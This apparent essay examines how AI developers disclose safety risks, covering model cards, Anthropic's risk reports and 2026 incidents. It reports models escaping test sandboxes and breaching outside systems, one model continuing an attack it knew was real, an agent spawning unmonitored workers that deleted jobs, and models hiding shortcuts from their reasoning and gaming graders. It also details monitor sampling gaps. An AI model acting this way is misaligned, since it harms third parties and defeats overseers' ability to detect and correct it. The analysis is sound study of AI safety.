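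The good reasons for silence usually justify leaving out details, but seldom justify saying nothing. A developer can report that a test took place, who ran it and what the report leaves out, without publishing instructions for an attack. Kolt and colleagues propose giving the most sensitive material to governments alone and removing developers' names from some reports that go to other companies. Similarly, the commitments that AI companies signed in Seoul in 2024 let them withhold information that would increase risk, or commercially sensitive information when the harm from revealing it would be out of proportion to the benefit to society; they should still share the more detailed material with their home governments (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*).

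Outsiders can check whether a developer's stated reason for silence explains the specific information it withheld. Fear of helping attackers can explain why a developer leaves out the prompts that broke its safeguards, but not why it will not say whether a government institute tested the model.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available free to anyone and described it as its most capable model yet, but published no model card. Critics told Nolan and Kahn that this broke several promises. At the White House in 2023, Google had agreed to publish a report for each major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art, covering safety evaluations, limitations and the results of adversarial testing. It made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct later that year and again in Seoul.

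Google replied on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". It did not answer questions about whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model. The next day, according to a timeline in PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, Google's head of product for Gemini said there was no model card because the release was "experimental". PauseAI campaigns against the current pace of AI development, so it is not neutral, but its timeline links to the documents and press reports it relies on.

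The six-page model card arrived on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and did not mention outside testing. Twelve days later, Google added a reference to external testers without naming them. Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, suggested two explanations to Fortune. Google might not have finished its safety testing, or it might have finished and had a policy of holding the results until it released the model to all its users. This is the same ambiguity as in Dye's model, at one of the richest companies in the world. Google said it had tested the model, but outsiders could not tell how complete the tests were.

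In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the outside testers and say when they tested. The first request would stop a company from postponing its report by calling a public release experimental. Under the last, outsiders would know what evidence exists even if Google withheld the results.

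Google answered that it was meeting its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute and other third parties had tested its models, including Gemini 2.5. Reporters had asked for this information in April, and it doesn't seem to have become less sensitive by the time Google answered. Google had also published a longer technical report in late June. It is unclear how much of this was a response to criticism, because Google had promised a report before the first critical articles appeared.

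### GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, two days before Google published its card. The new models were particularly good at programming, and OpenAI said they beat some of its existing models on certain tests. OpenAI released them without a system card and did not plan to write one. A spokesperson explained that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model", in a statement summarised by AllSides (2025). Nolan noted that the company's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, outperformed it on many benchmarks.

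OpenAI was more open about withholding a report than Google was, because it said that none was coming and explained why. It also had some basis for this in the White House promise, which covered only models more powerful than the state of the art. Security researchers were still unhappy, and one told CyberScoop that businesses were likely to use the model widely. OpenAI pointed to its framework, which focuses on severe harms and on deployments that could plausibly reach a new danger threshold.

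OpenAI's rule makes sense for catastrophic risks, where a weaker model adds little to what a stronger one already makes possible. It works less well for everyday failures, because a model that follows malicious instructions in a customer's email can cost that customer money even if a stronger model exists. The total harm also depends heavily on how many businesses use the model.

When OpenAI brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT in May, it still said the model was not at the frontier. But it also launched a Safety Evaluations Hub and promised to publish results from its internal safety tests more often, according to a summary of TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*. For customers, a regularly updated page of results may be more useful than a single document, provided that OpenAI can't leave out the tests that go badly.

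### Grok 4

xAI gave the public less than either of them when it released Grok 4 that July. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of any account of its safety testing "reckless" and a break with industry practice, as Fortune (2025) reported. Boaz Barak of OpenAI objected too. He named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and China's DeepSeek as companies that do publish such documents, according to Futurism. Both men work for competitors, and Barak's own employer had released GPT-4.1 without a system card three months earlier. Their point about industry practice still bears on what to infer, because silence is more telling when most of a company's peers have spoken.

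By late August, xAI had published its first model card and a new risk framework. A critic reviewed them in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* and found little that would reduce catastrophic risk. To address the danger that a model pursues its own aims, xAI required the model to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK before deployment, which the critic considers almost irrelevant to that danger. For misuse, xAI set a limit of one answer in 20 restricted queries, but the critic noted in a later edit that xAI did not say whether the model had met it. A developer can thus publish safety documents without disclosing whether its model meets the limits it set.

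xAI continued to publish safety documents. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (7 April 2026) has sections on malicious use, loss of control, cybersecurity, manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The criticism may have contributed, but so may California's SB 53, which also requires large developers to publish a transparency report for each model they release, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill. Experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute that summer still gave xAI a failing grade overall.

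### What a company risks by publishing

OpenAI did publish a safety report with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it released in February 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, promptly used the report to argue that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards its own framework required, and so had broken California law. OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards apply only when a high cybersecurity risk occurs together with long-range autonomy (the ability to operate independently over long periods) (Fortune, 2026). It believed the model lacked that ability, but admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

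The public benefits from an argument about a specific safeguard, whoever is right. But a company's lawyers may conclude that each detail in a system card gives someone a new way to accuse the company of breaking its word.

### Would a duty to disclose make firms test less?

After the Gemini release, Bankston told Nolan and Kahn that if companies kept failing to honour their promises, lawmakers would have to write transparency requirements that companies could not avoid. But in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, the economists Polinsky and Shavell (2010) showed that a duty to disclose can discourage firms from finding out about their risks. In their model, a firm can pay for a test that reveals how much harm its product will do, and customers then decide whether to buy.

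As a rough worked example, suppose a firm's profit falls by one unit for each unit of risk that customers believe its product carries. If the law requires disclosure, customers will on average put a tested product's risk at 0.5, because good and bad results cancel out. They will also put an untested product's risk at 0.5, so a firm gains nothing by paying for a test.

If disclosure is voluntary and three quarters of firms have evidence, customers assign a risk of 2/3 to a silent firm. A firm that tests can publish a result below 2/3 and withhold anything worse, which leaves it no worse off than if it had never tested. On average, this choice is worth 2/9 of a unit (about 0.22) to the firm, so any firm that can test for less than that will do so. In Polinsky and Shavell's fuller model, firms also adjust their prices to what they learn, so testing is still worth something to them when disclosure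 is mandatory, but always less than when it is voluntary.

Polinsky and Shavell find that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, but they could not find a simple rule for telling which. Under a mandate, customers learn the bad results as well as the good, and they can treat an untested product as average instead of suspecting something worse. Voluntary disclosure leads to more testing, so more good results come out.

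The result also depends on who pays for the harm. If firms must compensate customers for all of it, even when the firms were careful, customers don't need to know the risk before they buy, and the two systems become equivalent. Under a negligence rule, where a careful firm pays nothing, the original problem remains.

The warning is weaker for AI, for two reasons. In the model, harm falls on the people who buy the product, but an AI agent can also harm people who never agreed to use it, and a buyer's caution does little to protect them. AI developers also have reasons to test that are unrelated to publicity, because they need to know whether their systems work and are exposed to failures when they use those systems internally. A disclosure law is unlikely to stop that kind of testing. It could more easily discourage the expensive, open-ended search for rare and embarrassing failures, and Kolt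 and colleagues raise the same concern about rigorous safety tests.

Governments could require developers to run safety tests as well as disclose the results. Polinsky and Shavell agree that mandatory disclosure would be the better system if a government could perfectly regulate what firms find out, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do so. For example, American rules require bicycle manufacturers to test the brakes for a rider who weighs 150 pounds, but not for anyone heavier, even though bicycles change slowly and regulators had plenty of time to notice heavier riders. With AI, regulators would have to keep replacing the required tests as models learned to pass them.

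## What does a candid statement about unestablished safety contain?

Anthropic publishes the longest statements of this kind. It released its first risk report under its current policy in February 2026 and another, 186 pages long, on 14 August. Both times, it judged the risk from its models to be low. The reports are useful mainly because the company explains how it reached that judgement, where the evidence is weak and what went wrong, so readers can dispute specific points.

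### What Anthropic's policy requires

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since 8 July calls for a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers every model that was publicly available on a set date, at most 30 days before publication. It must also cover any unreleased model that the company judges to pose significantly more risk than the models it has already reported on. A model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically meets this test.

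Anthropic has to describe the threat models it considered and how it chose them. A threat model is a specific account of how harm could occur, such as a small group using an AI model to make a known pathogen. The company must give its evidence on what its AI models can do and how they behave, describe its safeguards, and assess the absolute risk that remains despite them. It must also give an overall assessment and explain whether the benefits justify the risk. If its safeguards have changed or fallen short since the last report, it must address that. It must also disclose each redaction.

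The policy also deals with reporting only marginal risk, which can be honest and still mislead. Suppose five developers offer equally capable models that together create a 1% chance per year of a catastrophic attack. If one developer withdrew its model, most attackers would switch to another, and the chance might fall to 0.95%. That developer's marginal risk is 0.05 percentage points. All five developers can truthfully report that figure, but their figures add up to only a quarter of the total risk.

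Anthropic therefore promises to acknowledge when its models pose "significant risks in absolute terms", even if its marginal contribution is small. If it finds that the absolute risk across the industry is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify continuing, it must also compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected its assessment, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal-risk argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it.

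These extra duties depend on Anthropic itself deciding that the risk is high, and so far it has graded its priority risks as low or very low. In February, Anthropic defined absolute risk as the risk the industry would pose if every developer had models and practices like its own. That is a good test of whether the company's conduct would be acceptable as a general rule, but it leaves out the danger people face from less careful developers.

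### The argument about misalignment

The August report's most developed argument concerns the risk that a misaligned model with wide access inside an organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic lists eight ways this could happen, including holding back effort on safety research, poisoning the training data of future models and escaping to outside computers. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out the argument step by step.

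Anthropic first argues that the eight pathways are sufficient and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. This narrows the question to misalignment that arises on its own during training and does harm through one of those pathways.

The company then separates known misalignment, which it has reason to think exists, from unknown misalignment. Unknown misalignment may be pervasive, meaning that it would appear in a broad range of situations and ought to show up in tests. Or it may be context-dependent, appearing only under conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each kind, the risk is a product of three terms:

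risk = chance that the misalignment exists × harm if it exists × share of the harm that nobody prevents

Anthropic grades most of these terms in words.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if it exists | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | No separate grade | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low, combined with harm | Low, combined with chance | Low |

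The chance of known misalignment is high because Anthropic has already seen examples. Anthropic considers the harm low because the models seemed to be trying too hard to complete their tasks and showed no sign of hidden aims. It argues against pervasive misalignment on the grounds that similar earlier models showed none, models it deliberately trained to misbehave were easy to spot, and its alignment tests had many chances to detect problems. These arguments apply less well to context-dependent misalignment, which appears less often.

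Anthropic relies largely on a four-step argument to show that harm would be prevented. A model set on causing harm would probably try many times, many of the attempts would happen where the company is monitoring, the monitors would catch at least one, and staff would then act. How well this works depends on where the attempts happen. One of Anthropic's monitors checks 25% of potentially impactful actions in the most common coding tools. If a model makes ten attempts there at random, the chance that this monitor samples at least one is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. For some other internal traffic involving tools, the sampling rate is 0.2%, and the same calculation gives about 2%. A separate monitor reads much of the models' written output, so total coverage is better, but Anthropic concedes that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps.

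Nearly all of this depends on what Anthropic calls Claim 1, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to undermine the oversight the company uses to evaluate and restrain them. If models can undermine that oversight, the absence of visible problems is weak rather than good evidence that there are few problems, and Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail.

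### What a verbal grade conceals

Some invented numbers show how sensitive such an argument is. Suppose that the chance of pervasive misalignment is 0.05, that the harm would be 0.2 on a scale where 1 is the worst catastrophe considered, and that a tenth of the harm would get past the safeguards:

0.05 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.001

The last term is the doubtful one. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI as thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that if pervasive misalignment is still unknown, the company has failed to detect it and is unlikely to have prevented its effects. A reader who agrees might set the unprevented share at 0.5:

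0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.005

The risk is now five times as high, although the reader accepted everything else. If Claim 1 is wrong, the other terms rise too, because a model that can hide its behaviour is also more likely to have a problem that nobody has noticed. Raising the first term to 0.15 brings the total to 0.015, fifteen times the original figure. Because these numbers share an assumption, they can all be too small for the same reason, and multiplying them can then give a falsely reassuring result.

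All three totals could be described as "low". Mowshowitz doubts that "very low", "low" and "medium" have strict definitions, and without them, nobody can say which of these totals would have changed Anthropic's grade.

Anthropic did estimate the risk of attacks with novel biological weapons. As Mowshowitz reports the figures, the company put the chance that a given threat actor makes a serious attempt at 1% to 10%, the chance of success at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then releases the weapon, deliberately or accidentally, at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying the low ends gives 1 in 200,000 for one actor, and the high ends give 1 in 500. Anthropic's totals of 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade are ten times higher, as they would be with ten such actors. Mowshowitz thinks even the high figure is too low, especially for accidental release. The high total is 400 times the low one,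 so the estimate is very uncertain, but because Anthropic gave a range for each step, Mowshowitz could identify the step he disagrees with.

Such numbers can also make a company seem to know more than it does. Nobody has measured how often a model hides its aims, so a figure of 0.05 might be little more than a guess. A range with an explanation of what would change it is still more informative than a single adjective.

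### What Anthropic disclosed in August

In February, Anthropic graded the risk from misalignment "very low but not negligible". In an April update it called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", and in August it raised the grade to "low". It attributed the August change to recent incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests, though it said its own arguments probably still supported "very low". Senior staff disagreed about the decision, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

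The company also revealed an unreleased model called Model 2. It was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, then Anthropic's strongest released model, and had not been through the full set of tests that precede a public release. Staff were using both models heavily for coding, agent work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trains but does not intend to release. Without the report, outsiders would have had little reason to suspect that the company was relying on a model stronger than any it sold.

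Anthropic was less confident than before about how close its models were to automating AI research, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. In one newer test, a model has to find the cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved, excluding those that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, handles reliably. Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Publishing these figures is more useful than saying only that the tests are saturated, because readers can see how far Model 2 is from that estimate.

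The most serious disclosure concerned biological weapons. Anthropic runs filters called classifiers that are meant to stop its models from helping anyone make such weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated roughly 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the records that would have led someone to review the chats. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even attackers with basic skills.

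Anthropic later had a model search everything the contractors had written. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, although a few conversations could have had both harmful and legitimate uses. The Next Web quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the discovery makes it more likely that there are "other, similar issues unknown to us".

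The gap already existed when Anthropic published its February report. Anthropic graded the risk from known biological and chemical weapons as "very low but not negligible" and listed the classifiers among its safeguards, but did not consider the contractor platforms. In August, it corrected the grade to "low". Candour could not have prevented this error, because a company can disclose only what it knows. But because Anthropic had published the grade and its reasons, it had a specific claim to correct.

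Anthropic also reported that its training process had repeatedly exposed models' written reasoning to the system that grades them. This happened in an estimated 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. A model graded on its reasoning may learn to write reasoning that looks good, and Anthropic's monitors depend on that reasoning being honest. Anthropic had believed it had fixed almost all such leaks, but then found more.

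Anthropic asked an instance of Mythos 5 to check the draft of the misalignment section against internal documents and staff messages. In a review that took 24 minutes, the model judged the section candid and largely faithful but criticised one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had redacted a whole incident, among the most informative about the models' alignment, when it could have published an abstract version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and printed the review. A model may be unreliable when assessing its own maker's report about models like itself, though in this case it criticised the company.

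### OpenAI on Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI made a much shorter and faster statement about Astra, a model it had not yet released. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Astra being at the "Critical" level in its safety framework. A model is at that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

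"Cannot rule out" precisely describes a status that is not established. OpenAI said what it was uncertain about, defined the threshold and announced interim measures, including a pause on internal Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Less than four weeks later, the company concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, which suggests the phrase was more than legal caution. As evidence, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI also built a test from 20 more recent ones, and during that test the model found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, Astra broke out of a protected browser and took control of a protected operating system.

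Once the capability was established, the case for release had to rest on safeguards, which OpenAI described less precisely. It judged that they "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" but did not say how much risk was left. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. So about one request in twelve got past the model's own refusals. If the same rate held for an attacker making ten unrelated attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%. Other safeguards, including separate classifiers and limits on who can use the advanced features, would then have to stop the attack. To judge the remaining risk, a reader needs to know how often all the safeguards fail together.

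OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack the surrounding computer systems instead of solving a difficult task. GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI noted that these tests ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards and did not represent normal use. As with the invoice agent, how much weight this result deserves depends on how many tests OpenAI ran.

### Google on Gemini 4 Argon

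A result in Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) shows why Anthropic's training leaks matter. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A company looking only at the reasoning would have overestimated how fast the problem was shrinking.

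Publishing this mistake is more candid than publishing most test scores, because other developers can check for the same error and outsiders learn how far to trust a model's stated reasons. Google also reported that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit such behavior, but that it tried to game its grading in rare cases during training.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more detailed, with sections on threat models, safeguards and independent testing. Its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons also covers whether the model recognised tests or deliberately underperformed in them. The report is a large change from the six-page card that Google published three weeks after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro. Still, its scope is narrower than that of Anthropic's report, because it covers one model, while Anthropic's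 has to cover the company's public models together with its riskiest unreleased ones.

### What a reader needs

Taken together, these documents suggest what a candid statement should tell a reader:

- which models it covers, including unreleased ones, and on what date
- which harms the company considered and which it left out
- what the evidence is, how many tests it rests on and which tests no longer tell the company anything
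- how much absolute risk remains after safeguards, preferably as a range, with marginal risk given separately
- which assumption the argument depends on most, and how far the total moves if it is wrong
- why the company is going ahead, who made the decision and who bears the risk
- what the last statement got wrong and what this one withholds

A small company could fit all this on a page. The maker of the invoice agent would report that its tests cannot rule out up to 150 unauthorised payments a day. With each payment capped at $200, customers could together lose up to $30,000 a day. The maker would also state its main assumption, that real invoices resemble the simulated ones, and report that the figure would be $300,000 if the true error rate were ten times higher. Customers can decide what to do far more easily with this information than with an assurance that the risk is low.

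Anthropic's August report covers most of the list. Its main weakness is that the misalignment argument includes no range for the remaining risk, so readers can't tell how much the grade depends on Claim 1. OpenAI was better at stating a threshold and the evidence that Astra had crossed it, and did so before release, when the information could still affect decisions by customers and governments.

### Admitting a problem and then ignoring it

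Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for disclosing so much, but complains that it repeatedly concedes a version of his objections without changing its conclusions. For example, the company treats context-dependent misalignment as a limited problem because it appears only in narrow conditions. But one such condition could be that the model is confident nobody is testing it. Misalignment of that kind would be hard to find and could still affect much of the model's real use. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations of its analysis but still grades the risk as low.

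The overall grade has a similar problem. Anthropic says the arguments probably support an overall risk grade of "very low", but it rates one part of that risk, deliberately engineered misalignment, as "low". The total cannot be smaller than one of its parts, so if "low" means the same thing in both grades, the arguments cannot support "very low" overall.

One reply is that Anthropic did settle on "low", and that the inconsistency is visible only because the company published its reasoning. That is a good defence of publishing, but it doesn't make the reasoning sound. Mowshowitz became slightly less confident that the risk was low, because he had expected stronger arguments and assumed these were Anthropic's best. A candid document can legitimately lower a reader's confidence in this way. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua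 and Barnes, 2026), written for the evaluator METR, also assessed the argument, but it drew only on the internal report, and Anthropic could veto its publication.

### Threat models that are too narrow

Mowshowitz also objects to the eight pathways. A company that explains how it handles eight listed dangers has shown that it can deal with dangers it anticipated, but the next serious problem may well be one it did not foresee. He adds that the analysis concentrates on models that intend harm and excludes sloppy work and honest mistakes, although recent incidents mostly involved damage that a model caused while pursuing something else.

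He is right about honest mistakes. In February, Anthropic counted "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations" among the possible causes of sabotage. By April, it had excluded honest mistakes from the threat model. It still counted unintended side effects of misaligned actions, however, so the objection about intention goes too far. The change also makes the risk grades harder to compare, because the grade rose from "very low" to "low" while the definition of what counted narrowed.

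The August report also describes an incident that the misalignment grade may not cover. An employee whose AI use nobody was monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster that held very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents, which ran unmonitored and without asking for permission, and accidentally deleted other people's jobs. If that was an honest mistake, the grade does not cover it, even though the same lack of monitoring would have helped a misaligned model.

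The exclusions belong next to the grade, because a reader who sees only the grade will probably assume that it covers every way an agent might cause a catastrophe by itself. Anthropic can fairly reply that no report can cover every danger and that a specific list is easier to criticise than a general promise of safety. It also published this incident, in a separate section on failures.

### Thresholds that move

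Anthropic rewrote two of its danger thresholds between February and August. The one for novel biological and chemical weapons used to apply to models that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers. It now applies to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, so that a well-funded team would no longer need to recruit one of the few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic says its models may give such attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold, according to The Next Web. Under the old wording, the company might have had to conclude that its models met the threshold.

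Companies do learn which thresholds were badly drawn, and the new version is more specific. Mowshowitz also accepts that rules nobody can ever relax would have to be lax from the start. But he wants a much higher bar for changing a rule when a model is about to break it, because a threshold is meant to settle the decision before the company has a product to release. Publishing the change, as Anthropic did, lets people notice it. A company could go further with little extra work by grading its models against both the old and the new wording in the first report after a change. Readers could then tell whether the risk had fallen or only the definition had changed.

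### Disclosure is not consent

The remaining objection would apply even to a perfect statement, because telling people about a risk does not mean they have agreed to bear it. A patient who reads about a medicine's side effects can refuse to take it, but someone who reads that an AI model might help a terrorist start a pandemic cannot opt out of that risk. Most of the people at risk will never read the report.

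In February, Anthropic concluded that its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test" because it keeps the company in a position to do beneficial things. Even if that is correct, the company is weighing benefits and dangers on behalf of people who had no part in the decision, and it gains a great deal from deciding that the benefits are greater. The marginal risk argument, that one company's withdrawal would change little, may be correct, but it does not help much because the people exposed have not consented to the risk from competitors either.

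Societies permit many activities that endanger bystanders, such as driving cars and running power stations, without asking each person at risk to consent. Requiring unanimous consent would rule out nearly all of these activities. But societies usually permit them through laws, licences and courts, which give the people at risk some say over the rules and some means of redress. A company's own assessment, however honest, does not have that authority.

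Disclosure still matters to this kind of collective consent, because voters and legislators cannot decide whether to accept a danger they don't know about. Anthropic concedes much of the point in its policy, writing that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are adequate. Until such bodies exist, a candid statement gives the public grounds to object, but the developer still decides whether to deploy.

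## How have staff, investors and the public responded to candid disclosure?

Developers watch what happens to companies that admit problems, and they have a reason to stay silent if they expect to lose staff or customers by being candid. The main test so far of how people respond to such admissions came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reported within about two weeks of each other that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests.

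### What the companies disclosed

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, reported an AI-powered break-in, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said its own models were responsible. The company had been testing how well they could attack computer systems, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The models escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers.

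OpenAI called these findings preliminary. The Record pointed out that the company did not disclose what data the models had reached or how long they had access. Executives elsewhere in the industry demanded more detail, Fortune (2026) reported, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions. On 28 July, OpenAI added that the models had entered four accounts on other online services during the incident and a few more during other tests.

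The most damaging details came in OpenAI's 26 August technical report, summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. About a month earlier, an internal team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission. The models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They also broke into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets such as passwords and keys. OpenAI found evidence that its training may have rewarded some of the behaviour that led to these breaches.

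In July, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, which readers could easily have taken to mean that the company's monitoring had worked. A statement written within days of an incident will always be incomplete, so a better test of candour is whether the company later adds the embarrassing parts. OpenAI did, although it might have struggled to leave them out because Hugging Face and several outside reviewers were examining the same events.

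Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests two days after OpenAI's announcement and published the results on 30 July. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, a Claude model had broken into the real systems of an outside organisation. The incidents involved three organisations, and the earliest was in April. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

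Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing company. For much of the time, the models mistook real systems for part of the exercise. One model, Opus 4.7, recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real and carried on, while the newest model stopped when it reached the same conclusion.

Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and listed several differences from OpenAI's. Some of these differences are real. OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown software flaw to reach the internet, while Anthropic's used a connection that somebody had left open. But the description fits the four Opus 4.7 runs badly, because a model that knows it is attacking a real company and continues has a problem beyond its network settings. Readers can make this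 objection because Anthropic published what the model did.

Meta followed with its own disclosure on 5 August. It blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and said it was investigating, according to Shepparton News. Its disclosure was the least clearly voluntary of the three, because the technology publication The Information had already reported the incident. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann cites a person familiar with the matter who said that the model had also changed the other company's internal systems.

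In September, Merken and Scarcella (2026) reported in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that outside researchers had since found more incidents allegedly involving agents linked to OpenAI. If the allegations are right, OpenAI's account was still incomplete, though the company may not have known about them.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI tightened the controls on its research systems, accepting that this would slow its research. It also paused some work on models and delayed the release of Astra. Its technical report lists more monitoring of its models' written reasoning and a central process for responding to incidents. After incidents that had triggered no disclosure rule, OpenAI asked California to extend the state's AI safety law, SB 53, to models still in training or testing, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin,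 2026). OpenAI had originally opposed that law.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. It promised continuous monitoring of future tests, stricter checks on the companies that run them, and talks with METR about an independent review. It also temporarily halted training, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a public incident database.

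The most concrete benefit of OpenAI's disclosure may be that it prompted Anthropic to carry out its own review. At least two organisations then learned about break-ins they had missed and could start repairing the damage. Anthropic commended OpenAI for publishing and urged other developers to conduct similar reviews.

### Victims and officials

Hugging Face responded warmly. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026) reports that its co-founder Thomas Wolf thanked OpenAI for its transparency. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's collaboration and argued that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret", a comment also reported in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Neither man was neutral. Hugging Face's business is built on openness, and OpenAI was helping it to investigate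 and had given it access to a restricted programme for cyber defenders. Their gratitude is still notable, because the victim of a breach has good reason to be angry.

Officials were less forgiving. Two days after Meta's statement, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, using Meta's disclosure to question its safeguards, its monitoring and how it authorises tests with weaker protections. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other states asked it to preserve documents. The subpoena arrived shortly before the technical report, so the report's frankness cannot have caused it. Officials were investigating a break-in that the victim had already made public.

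### Staff

The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September with a public warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He had joined earlier in the year because of the company's reputation for safety, according to The State of AI, a site that relays his interview with the Wall Street Journal. He told the newspaper that Anthropic's safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving ahead.

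Anthropic's openness about danger therefore helped it recruit Coxon, and perhaps also gave him a stricter standard to judge it by. In its reply, quoted in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, Anthropic pointed to its safeguards and said it had "always been transparent" about the risks. Transparency doesn't answer Coxon's accusation that the industry was taking a gamble, because a company can be open about a gamble and still be wrong to take it.

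David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). If many employees follow its advice, the companies could lose the people most likely to insist on an honest safety report.

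These departures are poor evidence of how staff viewed the summer's disclosures. *One week in AI safety* (2026) recounts that Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". He left five months before OpenAI reported anything about Hugging Face. Resignations are also a biased sample of staff opinion, because employees who read a frank report and decide to stay don't make the news.

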